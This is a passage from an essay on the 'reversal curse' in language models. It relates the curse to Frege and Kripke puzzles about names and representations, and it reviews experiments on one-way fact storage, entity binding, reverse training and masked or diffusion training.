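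The Cruise example has a flaw. In the online discussion of Berglund, Tong and colleagues' post *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, a reader objected that Cruise's mother goes by different names, and a co-author agreed that they should have highlighted another case. GPT-4's difficulty may therefore have come partly from one woman having two names. If so, the example could contain a Frege case after all, but it would concern the mother's names, not the word order.

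Answering the question about Pfeiffer's son also takes slightly more than reversing a statement. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is an identity statement about her, and its reversal is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother". Getting from there to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" requires replacing "mother of" with "son of" and knowing that Cruise is a man. This step is easy, but the invented celebrities are a cleaner test because each name and its description are meant to refer to the same person.

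### Multiple choice and the order of name and description

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on the same invented celebrities and tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. The table shows the range of scores across the six models. The open-question score measures how many of the words in the correct answer appeared in the model's reply.

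| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | the description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | the description | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | the name | 5–11% | 24–28% |

The models showed the reversal curse on the open questions, but on the multiple-choice questions, those trained with the name first did about equally well in both directions. Lin and colleagues conclude that these models can recognize that the description applies to the person, and that the curse is probably a weakness in backward recall.

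The results are odder for facts learned with the description first. A model could answer "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" when it had to produce the name, but did no better than chance when it had to pick the name from four options. To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Even when the question gave a description, the facts they wrote down usually began with a name. One model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton.

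Lin and colleagues infer that models tend to start from names when they look for a fact about a person. This explains all the results in the table. When the options are names, a model that learned the name first can recall the description that goes with each name and compare it with the question. A model that learned the description first cannot do this, because the description always came before the name in its training. Measurements of which words most influenced the answer also pointed to the names. Training for 20 rounds instead of three did not help, and neither did practice on multiple-choice questions about other invented people.

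The success on multiple-choice questions is therefore less impressive than it looks. A model that can only go from names to descriptions will still pass if it is given the names.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the celebrity test on the models of 2025 or 2026. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still illustrates the curse with GPT-4's answers about Cruise and his mother. That example is probably no longer much use as a test, because training text from after 2023 may contain the question together with its answer. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, an undated online course page, tells students that newer models are likely to answer the question correctly and hints that the reason is the date of the original study.

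Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the effect persists. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), a model that had learned invented marriages in only one order scored zero when tested in the other. Owain Evans, who helped discover the curse, still lists it in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026) as a fundamental limitation on what models can work out from facts that are in their training but not in the prompt, though he adds that the 2023 papers studied weaker models than today's.

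The closest thing to a rerun is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts of all kinds from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things, and a question counts as reversed if its answer is the thing Wikipedia mentions first. For example, a direct question asks where the band Oasis played their first gig, and the reversed question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

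Calderon and colleagues first checked whether a model had stored each fact by giving it the original passage up to the crucial word and seeing whether it continued correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. When GPT-5 could write out intermediate steps before answering ("thinking"), the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two. On multiple-choice questions, no model did appreciably worse on the reversed form, and nine did better.

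The nine-point gap is far smaller than the 96.6-point gap that Berglund and colleagues found when the description came before the name in the training text, but it doesn't show that newer models have learned to reverse facts. There is a lot of text about Oasis, and some of it probably mentions the Boardwalk before the band, so GPT-5 may have learned many of these facts in both orders. Only a test with invented facts, or with facts whose every appearance in the training text is known, can rule this out.

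### Why two modes of presentation do not predict the asymmetry

The invented celebrities seem at first to meet most of the conditions for a Frege case. In the training text, "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" stand for the same person. Strictly they stand for nobody, since Barrington does not exist, but the test on real parents doesn't have that problem. The model can give the description when prompted with the name, and does so under several wordings. It can't give the name when prompted with the description, unless the prompt also states who the director is.

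The reversal curse differs from a Frege case in the effect of learning the identity. If someone tells Fred that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, he can immediately combine what he knows under each name. In the experiment with invented celebrities, the model was trained on the identity itself and learned hardly anything else about Barrington, but it still could not produce her name from the description.

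Two modes of presentation also don't explain why the model fails in only one direction. Suppose that the model has one for the name and another for the description. A thinker who has both and accepts that A is B can already infer that B is A, because identity is symmetric. An astronomer who has found out that Hesperus is Phosphorus needs no second discovery to learn that Phosphorus is Hesperus. So the model should succeed in both directions if it has connected its two modes of presentation, and fail in both if it hasn't. But GPT-3 scored 96.7% in one direction and 0.1% in the other.

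Putting the point in terms of coordination doesn't help. Coordination, as Kit Fine defines it, is also symmetric, so it can't be missing in only one direction.

A defender of two modes of presentation could reply that the model never accepted the identity. It may have learned only which words follow "Daphne Barrington is", as a singer can learn the next line of a song in a language she doesn't speak. This would explain why it stays in Fred's position. But it would also remove the evidence that the model has any fact about Barrington, under either mode of presentation, and unless it has one, there is no Frege case to explain.

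On a more promising version of the reply, the model may have learned something real about Barrington, namely that she directed a certain film, but formed a new and unconnected representation when it read only about "the director" of that film. Explanations that appeal to a difference between an entity as input and the same entity as answer come close to this idea. Testing them requires looking inside the model, because scores on questions can't settle the matter. The reply also has to explain why the model doesn't connect the new representation to Barrington. A person who knows that Barrington directed the film needs only one way of thinking of her to answer "Who directed it?", because they can think of the film and remember who made it.

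The asymmetry also appears between expressions that don't corefer. In a third experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer particular questions, such as what their favourite book was as a child. Some instructions gave the question before the answer and others gave the answer first. When asked the questions, the models scored above 80% if the instructions had given the question first and below 7% if they had given the answer first. A question and its answer are not two names for one thing, so modes of presentation can't explain this result. The order of the training text can explain both this result and the celebrity results.

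Several readers of the post doubted that a model should reverse such sentences, because "is" often doesn't express identity. "The apple is red," for example, does not imply that red is the apple. A model that can't distinguish the two uses of "is" might be right not to reverse the sentence. But Berglund and colleagues chose descriptions that fit only one person, and showed the models other examples in both orders. If uncertainty about "is" explained the result, we would also expect a small rise in the probability of the right name, and the researchers found none.

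Models do somewhat better when the relation is plainly equality. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, researchers trained models on statements about new symbols, such as "a = b", then asked about statements that followed from them. On tests of symmetry, the models mostly did better than chance, but not consistently. However, a question about whether b = a mentions both symbols, so it is more like a multiple-choice question than a request to produce a name.

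### Forward and backward recall in people

People find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet. Berglund and colleagues mention this, but say they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their models. Experiments on memory support them.

In a standard experiment, people study pairs of unrelated words, and the experimenter later gives them one word and asks for the other. Kahana reviews the results in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* and reports that, with pairs of common words, people recall the first word from the second about as often as the second from the first, whether they saw the pair once or several times. These averages could be equal even if each pair had two separate links, one in each direction, with some pairs strong one way and some the other. Kahana therefore tested each pair twice, and success in one direction predicted success in the other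 almost perfectly. As Caplan et al. (2006) explain, a second test in the opposite direction gives nearly the same result as a repeat of the first test.

Human memory is asymmetric in other tasks. When people recall a list of words in any order they like, they are about twice as likely to follow a word with the one that came after it on the list as with the one that came before it. Nouns are better cues for adjectives than adjectives are for nouns, whichever came first during study. This resembles the advantage that names have over descriptions in Lin and colleagues' experiments. *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory* reports that, for words with related meanings, experimenters could change the forward and backward associations separately.

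Anticipation learning, one of the older procedures Kahana describes, is especially similar to the next-word prediction used to train language models. People repeatedly see the first word of a pair and have to produce the second. This often makes forward recall better than backward recall, probably because practice makes the second word easier to produce in general. But people can still recall the pairs backward, though less well, whereas GPT-3 showed no backward recall.

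In the online discussion of the reversal curse paper, one coauthor guessed that people also learn in one direction at a time, but avoid the problem by rehearsing a fact in their heads until they have encountered it in both orders. Someone learning Spanish, for example, might repeat "casa, house, casa, house". He called the guess highly speculative. If he is right, people and models differ in what they do with a fact after first encountering it.

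People find it hard to say the alphabet backwards. Psychologists treat this as a fact about how memory works, not as a sign that people have two modes of presentation of the letter Q. The human evidence gives us no reason to treat the reversal curse differently.

### What kind of recall failure it could be

Calderon and colleagues argue that the curse is a failure of recall. A model can recognise the answer to a reversed question even when it can't produce it, and thinking often lets the model recall the answer. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

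The tip-of-the-tongue comparison fits poorly with the invented celebrities. Someone with a name on the tip of her tongue can often reject wrong names and may know how the right one begins. If the model were in a similar state, it should give the right name at least a slightly higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tested for this difference and did not find it, so GPT-3 was not close to retrieving Daphne Barrington's name.

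The likelihood result does not rule out another kind of recall failure. Someone who knows all her friends' birthdays can say immediately when Anna was born. But if she is asked which friend was born on 3 March, her mind may go blank, without even a feeling that it was Anna rather than Tom. She can still find out by going through her friends one at a time, because she remembers the birthdays by name and not by date. We would not say that she has two modes of presentation of Anna.

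A simple model of memory, which Kahana sets out, shows how storage could work in this way. Each item is a list of numbers, or vector. To store a pair of items **a** and **b**, the memory multiplies every number in **b** by every number in **a** and adds the resulting grid to what is already there. After *L* pairs it contains

W = **b**₁**a**₁ᵀ + **b**₂**a**₂ᵀ + … + **b**_L**a**_Lᵀ.

If the vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, multiplying W by the first item of a pair gives exactly the second, W**a**ₖ = **b**ₖ. Multiplying W by the second item gives zero, because **b**ₖ is orthogonal to every **a** in the sum. To recall the first item from the second, the memory must also store the products **a**ₖ**b**ₖᵀ.

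W still contains the information about **a**ₖ. Someone with access to the whole grid could recover the first item by swapping the rows and columns, since Wᵀ**b**ₖ = **a**ₖ. But no cue does this in the memory's normal operation. The link from **b**ₖ to **a**ₖ is absent, rather than weak or blocked, so there is no reason to expect the right item to come out even slightly ahead of a random one. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a similar distinction for models that can fill in missing words anywhere in a text: a reversed fact may be available in such a model even though the reversed question cannot retrieve it.

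Language models are much more complicated than this grid. Still, Berglund and colleagues cite work by Mor Geva and others, who hold that models store facts as directed pairs, in which a key leads to a value. They also cite an experiment in which researchers edited a fact inside a model and the edit did not carry over to the reverse direction.

A one-way store would also explain the successes. A multiple-choice question about a description gives the model the names, so it can start from each one. Thinking may work partly because it lets a model generate its own candidates. One participant in the online discussion found that GPT-4 usually identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son when prompted to list famous people and their mothers first. The woman in the example finds out whose birthday is on 3 March in the same way. Calderon and colleagues believe thinking mainly helps a model reach the stored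 fact directly, but their results don't show how often it works by going through candidates instead.

Berglund and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model has drawn the reverse conclusion but doesn't express it, because models learn to predict what people would write and people may seldom write the reversed sentence. This is hard to rule out, but it fits poorly with the results for the invented celebrities. A question such as "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?" requires a name as its answer, and the same model readily gave names for the people whose descriptions had come before their names.

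The reversal curse is therefore best understood as a failure of recall, in which a model stores a fact so that it can be retrieved from only one of the two terms it connects. A model trained on both orders may learn two one-way links, and so have something like two copies of one fact, but the results of the original experiments can be explained without assuming even that.

The finding is also weak evidence for narrow content. The direction of a link is internal to the model, so an exact duplicate would share it. But the direction determines when the model can use a fact, not how it takes the world to be. Someone who identifies narrow content with conceptual role could reply that direction matters to content because a one-way link affects which conclusions the model can draw. By that standard, though, people who can say the alphabet forwards but not backwards would have an odd sort of content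 for each letter.

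## The same entity as input and as answer

A language model reads the name "Paris" in some sentences and has to predict it in others. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that it represents the city differently in the two cases and fails to connect the two representations. When the name is in the input, the lower layers turn it into a representation of the city, which later layers can use to find facts about it. When the name is the answer, a representation of the city forms in the upper layers, just before the output. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, which it can often do without making the two representations match.

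Wang and Sun see this as a case of the binding problem, an old question in cognitive science and neuroscience about how a mind joins pieces of information it has processed separately. Someone looking at a red square and a green circle, for example, has to join the red to the square. In Wang and Sun's own example, which resembles Frege's, a person who reads two descriptions of Paris connects both to one concept. They suspect that language models lack this ability even when the two occurrences of an entity share a name.

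The conjecture would explain the reversal curse. Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Ann's teacher is Ben". It learns to predict "Ben" after "Ann", which links Ann as input to Ben as answer. To produce the name of Ben's pupil, the model has to get from Ben as input to Ann as answer, but the training sentence used neither name in that role.

A toy example shows why one shared representation would help a model infer the reverse of a fact it has learned. Each person is a point on a plane, and each relation is a fixed move. "Teacher" is three steps to the right, and the model has learned from facts about other people that "pupil" is three steps to the left. If Ann is at (1, 2), learning that Ben is her teacher puts him at (4, 2). The model can then infer that Ann is Ben's pupil without further training, because three steps to the left of (4, 2) is Ann's point. If each person instead has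 two points, one for reading and one for answering, learning the fact puts Ben's answering point at (4, 2), but his reading point may be at (7, 5). Three steps to the left of that is (4, 5), and there is no reason for Ann's answering point to be there.

### Entities with and without names

To test the conjecture, Wang and Sun trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on facts about invented entities. Some pairs of entities appeared in both directions, so that the models could learn which relations were inverses of each other. Other pairs appeared in only one direction, and Wang and Sun tested the models on the missing direction.

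In one version, each entity had its own embedding, so the model never had to assemble an entity from the parts of a name. Wang and Sun measured success by mean reciprocal rank, the average score over all questions. For each question, the model ranks the possible answers by probability, and its score is one divided by the rank of the right answer, so second place scores 1/2. A model that ranked the right answer first three times out of four, and fourth the rest of the time, would average about 0.81. The transformers averaged between 0.81 and 0.975, so they had largely learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction.

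Wang and Sun then gave the entities names of two tokens each, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

This contrast is the best evidence for their account. The one-way storage described in the previous section does not seem to be the whole explanation. It would make a model fail in reverse even with only one representation of each entity, so the models with an embedding for each entity should have failed too. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the curse to a bias from left-to-right training and finds that models do understand inverse relations. That bias may well contribute, but Wang and Sun's transformers could overcome it when they did not have to process names.

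A second token matters so much because a model that is given the name "Daphne Barrington" has to combine "Daphne" and "Barrington" into a representation of one person before it can use stored information about her. To answer with her name, it only has to produce "Daphne" and then "Barrington", and nothing in training forces it to form the combined representation before it starts to answer.

A model can use the same embedding table to read and predict tokens, which engineers call tying the embeddings. With two-token names, Wang and Sun's models scored 0.0% with or without tying. This makes sense because tying gives "Daphne" the same list of numbers as input and as output, but the table has no entry for Daphne Barrington.

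### Predicting the concept

If the problem is that models predict names rather than entities, a model that predicts entities should do better. Wang and Sun tried this with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict an internal representation of the answer, in this case the one it would form on reading the answer's name. The model's representation of an entity as the answer then has to match its representation of the same entity as input.

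This restored much of the ability to reverse facts, even though the entities' names still spanned several tokens. The best score was 0.864, but scores fell as the models got deeper, down to 0.230.

The experimenters also have to specify in advance where the concepts are in a sentence, and so which tokens the model should combine and what it should predict. Ordinary text doesn't come with this information. Supplying it is easy when every sentence has the same form and every name has two tokens. But in a newspaper article, one person may appear as a full name, a surname, a job title and "she", and working out which of these refer to the same person is a large part of the problem that binding is supposed to solve. Wang and Sun describe learning to bind concepts "with less human scaffolding" as an open challenge.

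### How learning about one entity changes another

Wang and Sun propose a second cause of the reversal curse, which they call entanglement. When a model learns something about one entity, its representations of others also change because of how training adjusts the weights.

Take a layer that turns a list of activations **h** into an output **y** by multiplying it by a grid of weights W:

**y** = W**h**.

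Suppose the model is learning a fact about entity 1, whose activations are **h**₁. Let **g**₁ be the gradient of the error with respect to the output **y**₁, meaning the direction in which a change to **y**₁ would increase the error fastest. Training moves the weights a small step the other way, and η sets the size of the step:

ΔW = −η **g**₁**h**₁ᵀ.

The model uses the same weights for entity 2. Its output therefore changes as well, by

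Δ**y**₂ = ΔW**h**₂ = −η **g**₁(**h**₁ · **h**₂).

The dot product **h**₁ · **h**₂ measures how much the activations of the two entities overlap. If it is zero, entity 2 does not change. Otherwise, entity 2 moves along the same line as entity 1, even though the fact was not about entity 2.

For example, let the activations be (1, 1, 0) for Daphne Barrington and (0, 1, 1) for another woman, Daphne Moore. The middle number might reflect their shared first name. Their dot product is

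(1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 1) = 1,

while the dot product of Barrington's activations with themselves is 2. So when the model learns something about Barrington, its output for Moore changes half as much as its output for Barrington. If −η**g**₁ is (0.1, −0.2), Barrington's output changes by (0.2, −0.4) and Moore's by (0.1, −0.2).

Wang and Sun found that models were worse at reversing facts when more entities shared the tokens in their names, as we would expect from the formula. The memory grid in the previous section avoided this interference only because we assumed that all its items were orthogonal.

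Wang and Sun added memory layers to reduce the overlap. A memory layer has many slots, and each input activates only a few of them, so two entities rarely use the same ones. This further improved the models' ability to reverse facts.

But overlap is sometimes useful. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" share no tokens, and if they also activate separate slots, then **h**₁ · **h**₂ = 0 and nothing the model learns about Twain in that layer will change its output for Clemens. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their memory layer would make learning harder where there are synonyms. A change that helps a model with the reversal curse could therefore make it more prone to ordinary Frege cases.

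### From answer to input in two-step questions

Wang and Sun's evidence for two representations is mostly indirect, since it comes from which models succeed and which fail. More direct evidence comes from questions in which the same entity has to be an answer and then an input. For example, if Alice's son is Bob and Bob's wife is Carol, who is the wife of Alice's son? To answer without writing out the intermediate step, a model has to identify Bob as Alice's son and then find Bob's wife.

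*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies such questions in a looped transformer, which passes a text through the same layers twice. An ordinary transformer may identify Bob only after the text has passed the layers that store the fact about his wife. In a looped transformer, the text passes through those layers again, so this can't be why it fails.

Fu and colleagues invented two groups of 500 entities and trained the model on all the single-step facts about both. They included two-step questions about only the first group. The model then correctly answered 71.1% of new two-step questions about the first group and 8.3% of those about the second.

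When they looked inside the model after the first pass, they found that it had identified the entity in the middle, giving the right one a probability of 1.000 in both groups. But its internal state was not much like the embedding it used when it read that entity's name. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, was 0.33 for the first group and 0.27 for the second. These findings are compatible because the state only has to match Bob's embedding better than anyone else's for the model to predict "Bob".

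Fu and colleagues then mixed the state with the embedding of whichever entity the model was predicting. With one part embedding to nine parts state, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With roughly equal parts, it approached 100% for both groups. They did not train the model further, and they used its own prediction to choose the embedding, so they added no information about who Bob was. The model already had both facts and could combine them once Bob appeared in the form it normally receives as input.

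Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, ran a similar test in the opposite direction. They built a looped transformer that passes the middle entity to the second pass as an embedding, and it answered about 99% of two-step questions about entities that had never been in the middle during training. As they predicted, the model failed when it passed on the internal state instead. Accuracy fell to 2%, although the model still identified the right middle entity for at least 99.9% of the questions.

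The same altered model answered 92–94% of new questions about the other group, whose entities had been in the middle during training. So a model can learn to use an entity's answer form as an input, but in this experiment it did not learn to do this for new entities. Zhang and Chen note that looped models in other studies did generalise after training on many more two-step questions for each fact.

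The right form is not always enough, either. The 99% came from a model that Zhang and Chen trained to predict only the answers. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers train language models, its average accuracy peaked at 78% and ended at 49%, even though it could still recall the separate facts. Fu and colleagues' remedy, a network with the mixing built in, never exceeded 1.2% in Zhang and Chen's setting. Zhang and Chen think this is because the network can copy an answer from the first pass and so avoid learning to combine facts. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the facts they learn involve only invented entities and relations.

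### Input and output in larger models

Many larger models have separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that GPT-2 uses one table for both, while Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen3 models use two. In a version of OLMo-1B with two tables, the average cosine similarity between a token's two embeddings was 0.012.

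That figure alone means little, because two tables could contain the same arrangement of tokens and differ only by a rotation. Lopardo and colleagues therefore rotated one table to fit the other as well as possible, which raised the similarity to 0.440. The best linear transformation raised it to 0.574, so the two arrangements are related but not the same. However, this comparison covers only single tokens at the very beginning and end of the model, and an entity representation forms in between.

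Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) offer evidence on the other side in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They took a model's internal state at the last token of a name, such as "tower" in "Eiffel tower", and fed it back into the model without the surrounding text. They also trained a short input for each layer that prompted the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. One of the best models reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, so its success with names did not just reflect a general ability to repeat what it had read. States from the middle layers worked best. Morand and colleagues conclude that models develop specific mechanisms for representing and handling entities.

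A model can therefore get from the input form of an entity to its name, at least for entities that are common in the training text, which the models reproduced best. But copying a name is easier than reversing a fact. In this experiment, the model has just read the name, and a specially trained input prompts it to copy that name. The reversal curse arises when the model reads about something else and has to get from that to the entity.

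*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) examined that situation in three small models, using descriptions of 200 everyday objects. A model's state after reading a description resembled its state after reading the right name more than chance would predict, in a comparison with ten similar names. But the evidence that the model used this information was mixed. Copying the states from the whole description into another prompt made the name more likely, while copying a single state from the middle of the network had only a weak effect.

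These results count against a strict version of Wang and Sun's conjecture, in which the form an entity takes as input is unrelated to the form it takes as an answer. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which the two forms share information but a model cannot always use one in place of the other.

### Two Paderewskis

Frege's Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for one thing. The split that Wang and Sun describe occurs within a single name, as it does in Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979). Kripke's example is Peter, who believes that Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are two different men. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when speaking of the pianist and "Paderewski had no musical talent" when speaking of the politician.

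We normally assume that if a competent speaker sincerely accepts a sentence, he believes what it says. Kripke calls this the disquotational principle. It implies that Peter believes both that Paderewski had musical talent and that Paderewski had none. Yet Peter has made no mistake in logic, and he could not discover by reflection alone that one of these beliefs must be false. Kripke draws no conclusion about which beliefs Peter really has, but the example shows that the puzzle can arise without a second name or a translation. In terms of mental files, Peter has two files with the same label.

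Kripke also argues that two such representations can contain the same information. Many people could say only that Richard Feynman was a leading physicist, and they would say the same about Murray Gell-Mann. They can still wonder whether the two names refer to the same man.

If a model had separate representations of Ben as input and as answer, it would resemble Peter, who has two representations under one name. This split would also explain why the model fails in only one direction, which two modes of presentation tied to two names can't explain. Because the model reads from left to right, a sentence links one entity's input representation to another's answer representation, so the link has a direction.

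Peter, however, has opinions about Paderewski in both files. It is less clear that a model has any opinions about Ben under the form it uses when he is the answer, since that form may be only a stage in producing his name. If so, the reversal curse could still be a failure of recall, as when people understand the word "perspicacious" but never think of it when they are looking for a word.

This objection is weaker against the two-step questions, because there the model does come up with Bob. It has identified him as Alice's son and has stored a fact about his wife, but it can't combine the two. Fred was in the same position when he wanted to please Clemens and believed that Twain was vain. Mixing in Bob's embedding had the effect that learning "Twain is Clemens" would have on Fred, which is the fourth check for a Frege case. This is the closest finding so far to two uncoordinated representations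 of one thing.

The causes are different, though. Peter keeps two files because he heard about Paderewski in two settings and reasonably concluded that there were two men. He would merge the files if somebody told him they were the same man. The looped transformer never had evidence that there were two Bobs. Its representations differ because of how it processes any name, and Fu and colleagues connected them by changing its internal state, without teaching it a new fact. The closest thing to an identity statement that its training text could include is "Bob is Bob".

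The experiments also give little support to narrow content. The difference between the two forms of Bob is internal, but both identify the same entity, and Fu and colleagues closed the gap without adding any information about him. As with Kripke's physicists, two different representations can attribute the same properties to their object. A defender of conceptual role could reply that the two forms have different contents because they lead to different conclusions. On that view, mixing in the embedding changed the content of the model's thought about Bob, but it seems only to have let the model use what it had already learned.

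## Models trained to reverse facts: one stored fact or two

Wang and Sun taught small models to reverse facts by having them predict concepts instead of names. Other researchers have largely removed the reversal curse by changing the training text or which words the model has to predict. After such training, a model trained on the statement that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" can also name the film's director. It may store one record of the fact that it uses in both directions, or a separate record for each direction. Correct answers in both directions are compatible with either possibility, so they don't establish that the model has a single way of representing Barrington.

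### Reversed copies of the training text

The most direct remedy is to train the model on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, tried several ways to reverse the text. Reversing it word by word turns "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to". A second method reverses the sentence but keeps each name intact, giving "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to". A third cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks. The model still predicts the next token from left to right, so the reversed text is like a second language it has to learn.

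Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2 model on statements about the invented celebrities that put the name first. They then gave the model descriptions and asked for the names. Accuracy was 0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 89.7% when the training text was reversed with names kept intact, and 99.0% when it was reversed in random chunks.

Golovneva and colleagues also gave models all the details in an invented person's biography and asked whose it was. Models trained on reversed text with names kept intact gave the right full name 99.0% of the time, but when asked for the last name alone, they were right only 0.3% of the time. Models trained on text reversed word by word were right 99.3% of the time for last names and 0.0% for full names. Golovneva and colleagues explain that a model may be able to produce the later part of a name only after writing the earlier part, and in text reversed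 word by word, the last name comes first. A person who knows that the answer is Daphne Barrington can give either part of her name. These models could pass one test of whether they knew who someone was and fail another that seems to require the same knowledge.

### Filling in blanks

In masked-word training, the model predicts hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. If the hidden words are "Daphne Barrington", the model has to predict the director's name from the film, as it would to answer the reversed question.

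Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, trained two GLM models, which can learn by either blank-filling or next-token prediction, on the invented celebrities using each method. Both models scored 0% on reversed questions with next-token prediction, but with blank-filling the smaller model scored 88% and the larger one 74%. Wu, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning*, report about 99% for BERT, an older model that learned by filling in blanks, but BERT only had to classify sentences, which is easier than producing a name.

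Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the difference with a rule of probability. For a sentence that consists of just A followed by B,

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B).

Both sides give the probability of the whole sentence, but next-token training teaches a model only the factors on the left. The model can learn these perfectly and still give poor estimates of the factors on the right.

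The share of text hidden during training also matters. On a simple task with invented pairs, Kitouni and colleagues found that models trained with a fixed masking rate scored 21% forwards and 22% in reverse, while models trained with a varying rate scored 100% in both directions. At a low fixed rate, a long name is rarely hidden in full, so the model can often complete it from the part that remains.

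*Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to ordinary next-token models. Masked fine-tuning gives the model a prompt containing a text with some tokens hidden and trains it to write out the full text from left to right. This raised the score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights on reversed questions about the celebrities from 0% to 94.9%, measured by the share of the right answer's words that appeared in its reply. The benefit disappeared when Pan and colleagues filled the prompt with random tokens instead, which shows that the model needed the clues in the partly hidden text.

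### Why masked diffusion models do better

A masked diffusion model learns by filling in blanks in text. The share of tokens blanked out varies between none and all during training. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps.

These models reverse facts better than next-token models do, though far from reliably. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA, a diffusion model, on statements of the form "A's parent is B". It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time, "Who is B's child?" 46.7% of the time and "Whose parent is B?" 24.9% of the time. But it also scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as "Who is A's parent?" Some of its errors on reversed questions may therefore come from the new wording.

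Masking alone doesn't explain even this partial success, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Hiding A in "A is B" trains a model to fill in "___ is B", but the reversed question is "B is ___", with the blank after B instead of before it. It isn't obvious why training on the first task should help with the second.

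Jeon and colleagues answer this for a diffusion model with a single layer, by separating what the model stores from how it retrieves it. When the model scores A as a candidate for the blank, B contributes

α × Y(A, B).

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports the answer A, regardless of where B stands in the sentence. B's contribution to the score of A is Y(A, B) multiplied by α, the attention weight from the blank to B, which depends on their positions. Suppose training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B) to 6. If α is 0.5 when the blank comes first and 0.3 when it comes last, B adds 3 to the score of A in the first case and 1.8 in the second. The model can therefore use the same stored number to answer the reversed question, as long as α is still large enough. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together.

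They tested this by training one-layer models on sequences of ten tokens in one order only. A next-token model scored 0% in reverse, while diffusion models scored between 11.5% and 99.8%, depending on how they encoded position. As the theory predicts, the lowest score came from a method in which position changes the stored information itself, and the highest from one in which position only adds a constant to the attention score. Among larger models trained to name a parent's child, the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream scored 48.3% and 50.0% in reverse, while three next-token models scored between 0.5% and 15.9%.

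This theory explains reversal without assuming that the model stores one record for both directions. The support that A gives to B, Y(B, A), and the support that B gives to A, Y(A, B), are separate numbers. Next-token training on "A is B" strengthens only Y(B, A). Masked training strengthens both because it sometimes hides A and sometimes hides B.

### Testing for two entries

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for separate entries inside trained models. They write a fact as "A > B", where A is the source, B is the target and ">" is the relation, and its reverse as "B < A". They compared next-token prediction, masked-word training and the masked fine-tuning of Pan and colleagues, using four datasets:

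- Simple Reversal has 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse.
- Nonsense Entities has comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
- Fictional Celebrity has the invented people from the original reversal curse experiment.
- Semantic Structure has a hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names, in which "gruds" (dogs) are a type of "abmes" (mammals).

The experiments on Simple Reversal used models trained from scratch. Those on the other datasets used BERT for masked-word training and versions of Google's Gemma 3 for the other two methods. The training data included many facts in both directions, so that the models could learn that the relations were reversible. The test used facts that had appeared only forwards in training.

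Models trained with next-token prediction scored close to 0% on the reversed questions. The table gives the results of the other two methods on three of the datasets. The last column shows the results when the researchers never hid the source, so the model never had to predict it from the rest of the sentence.

| Dataset | Masked-word training | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
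| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
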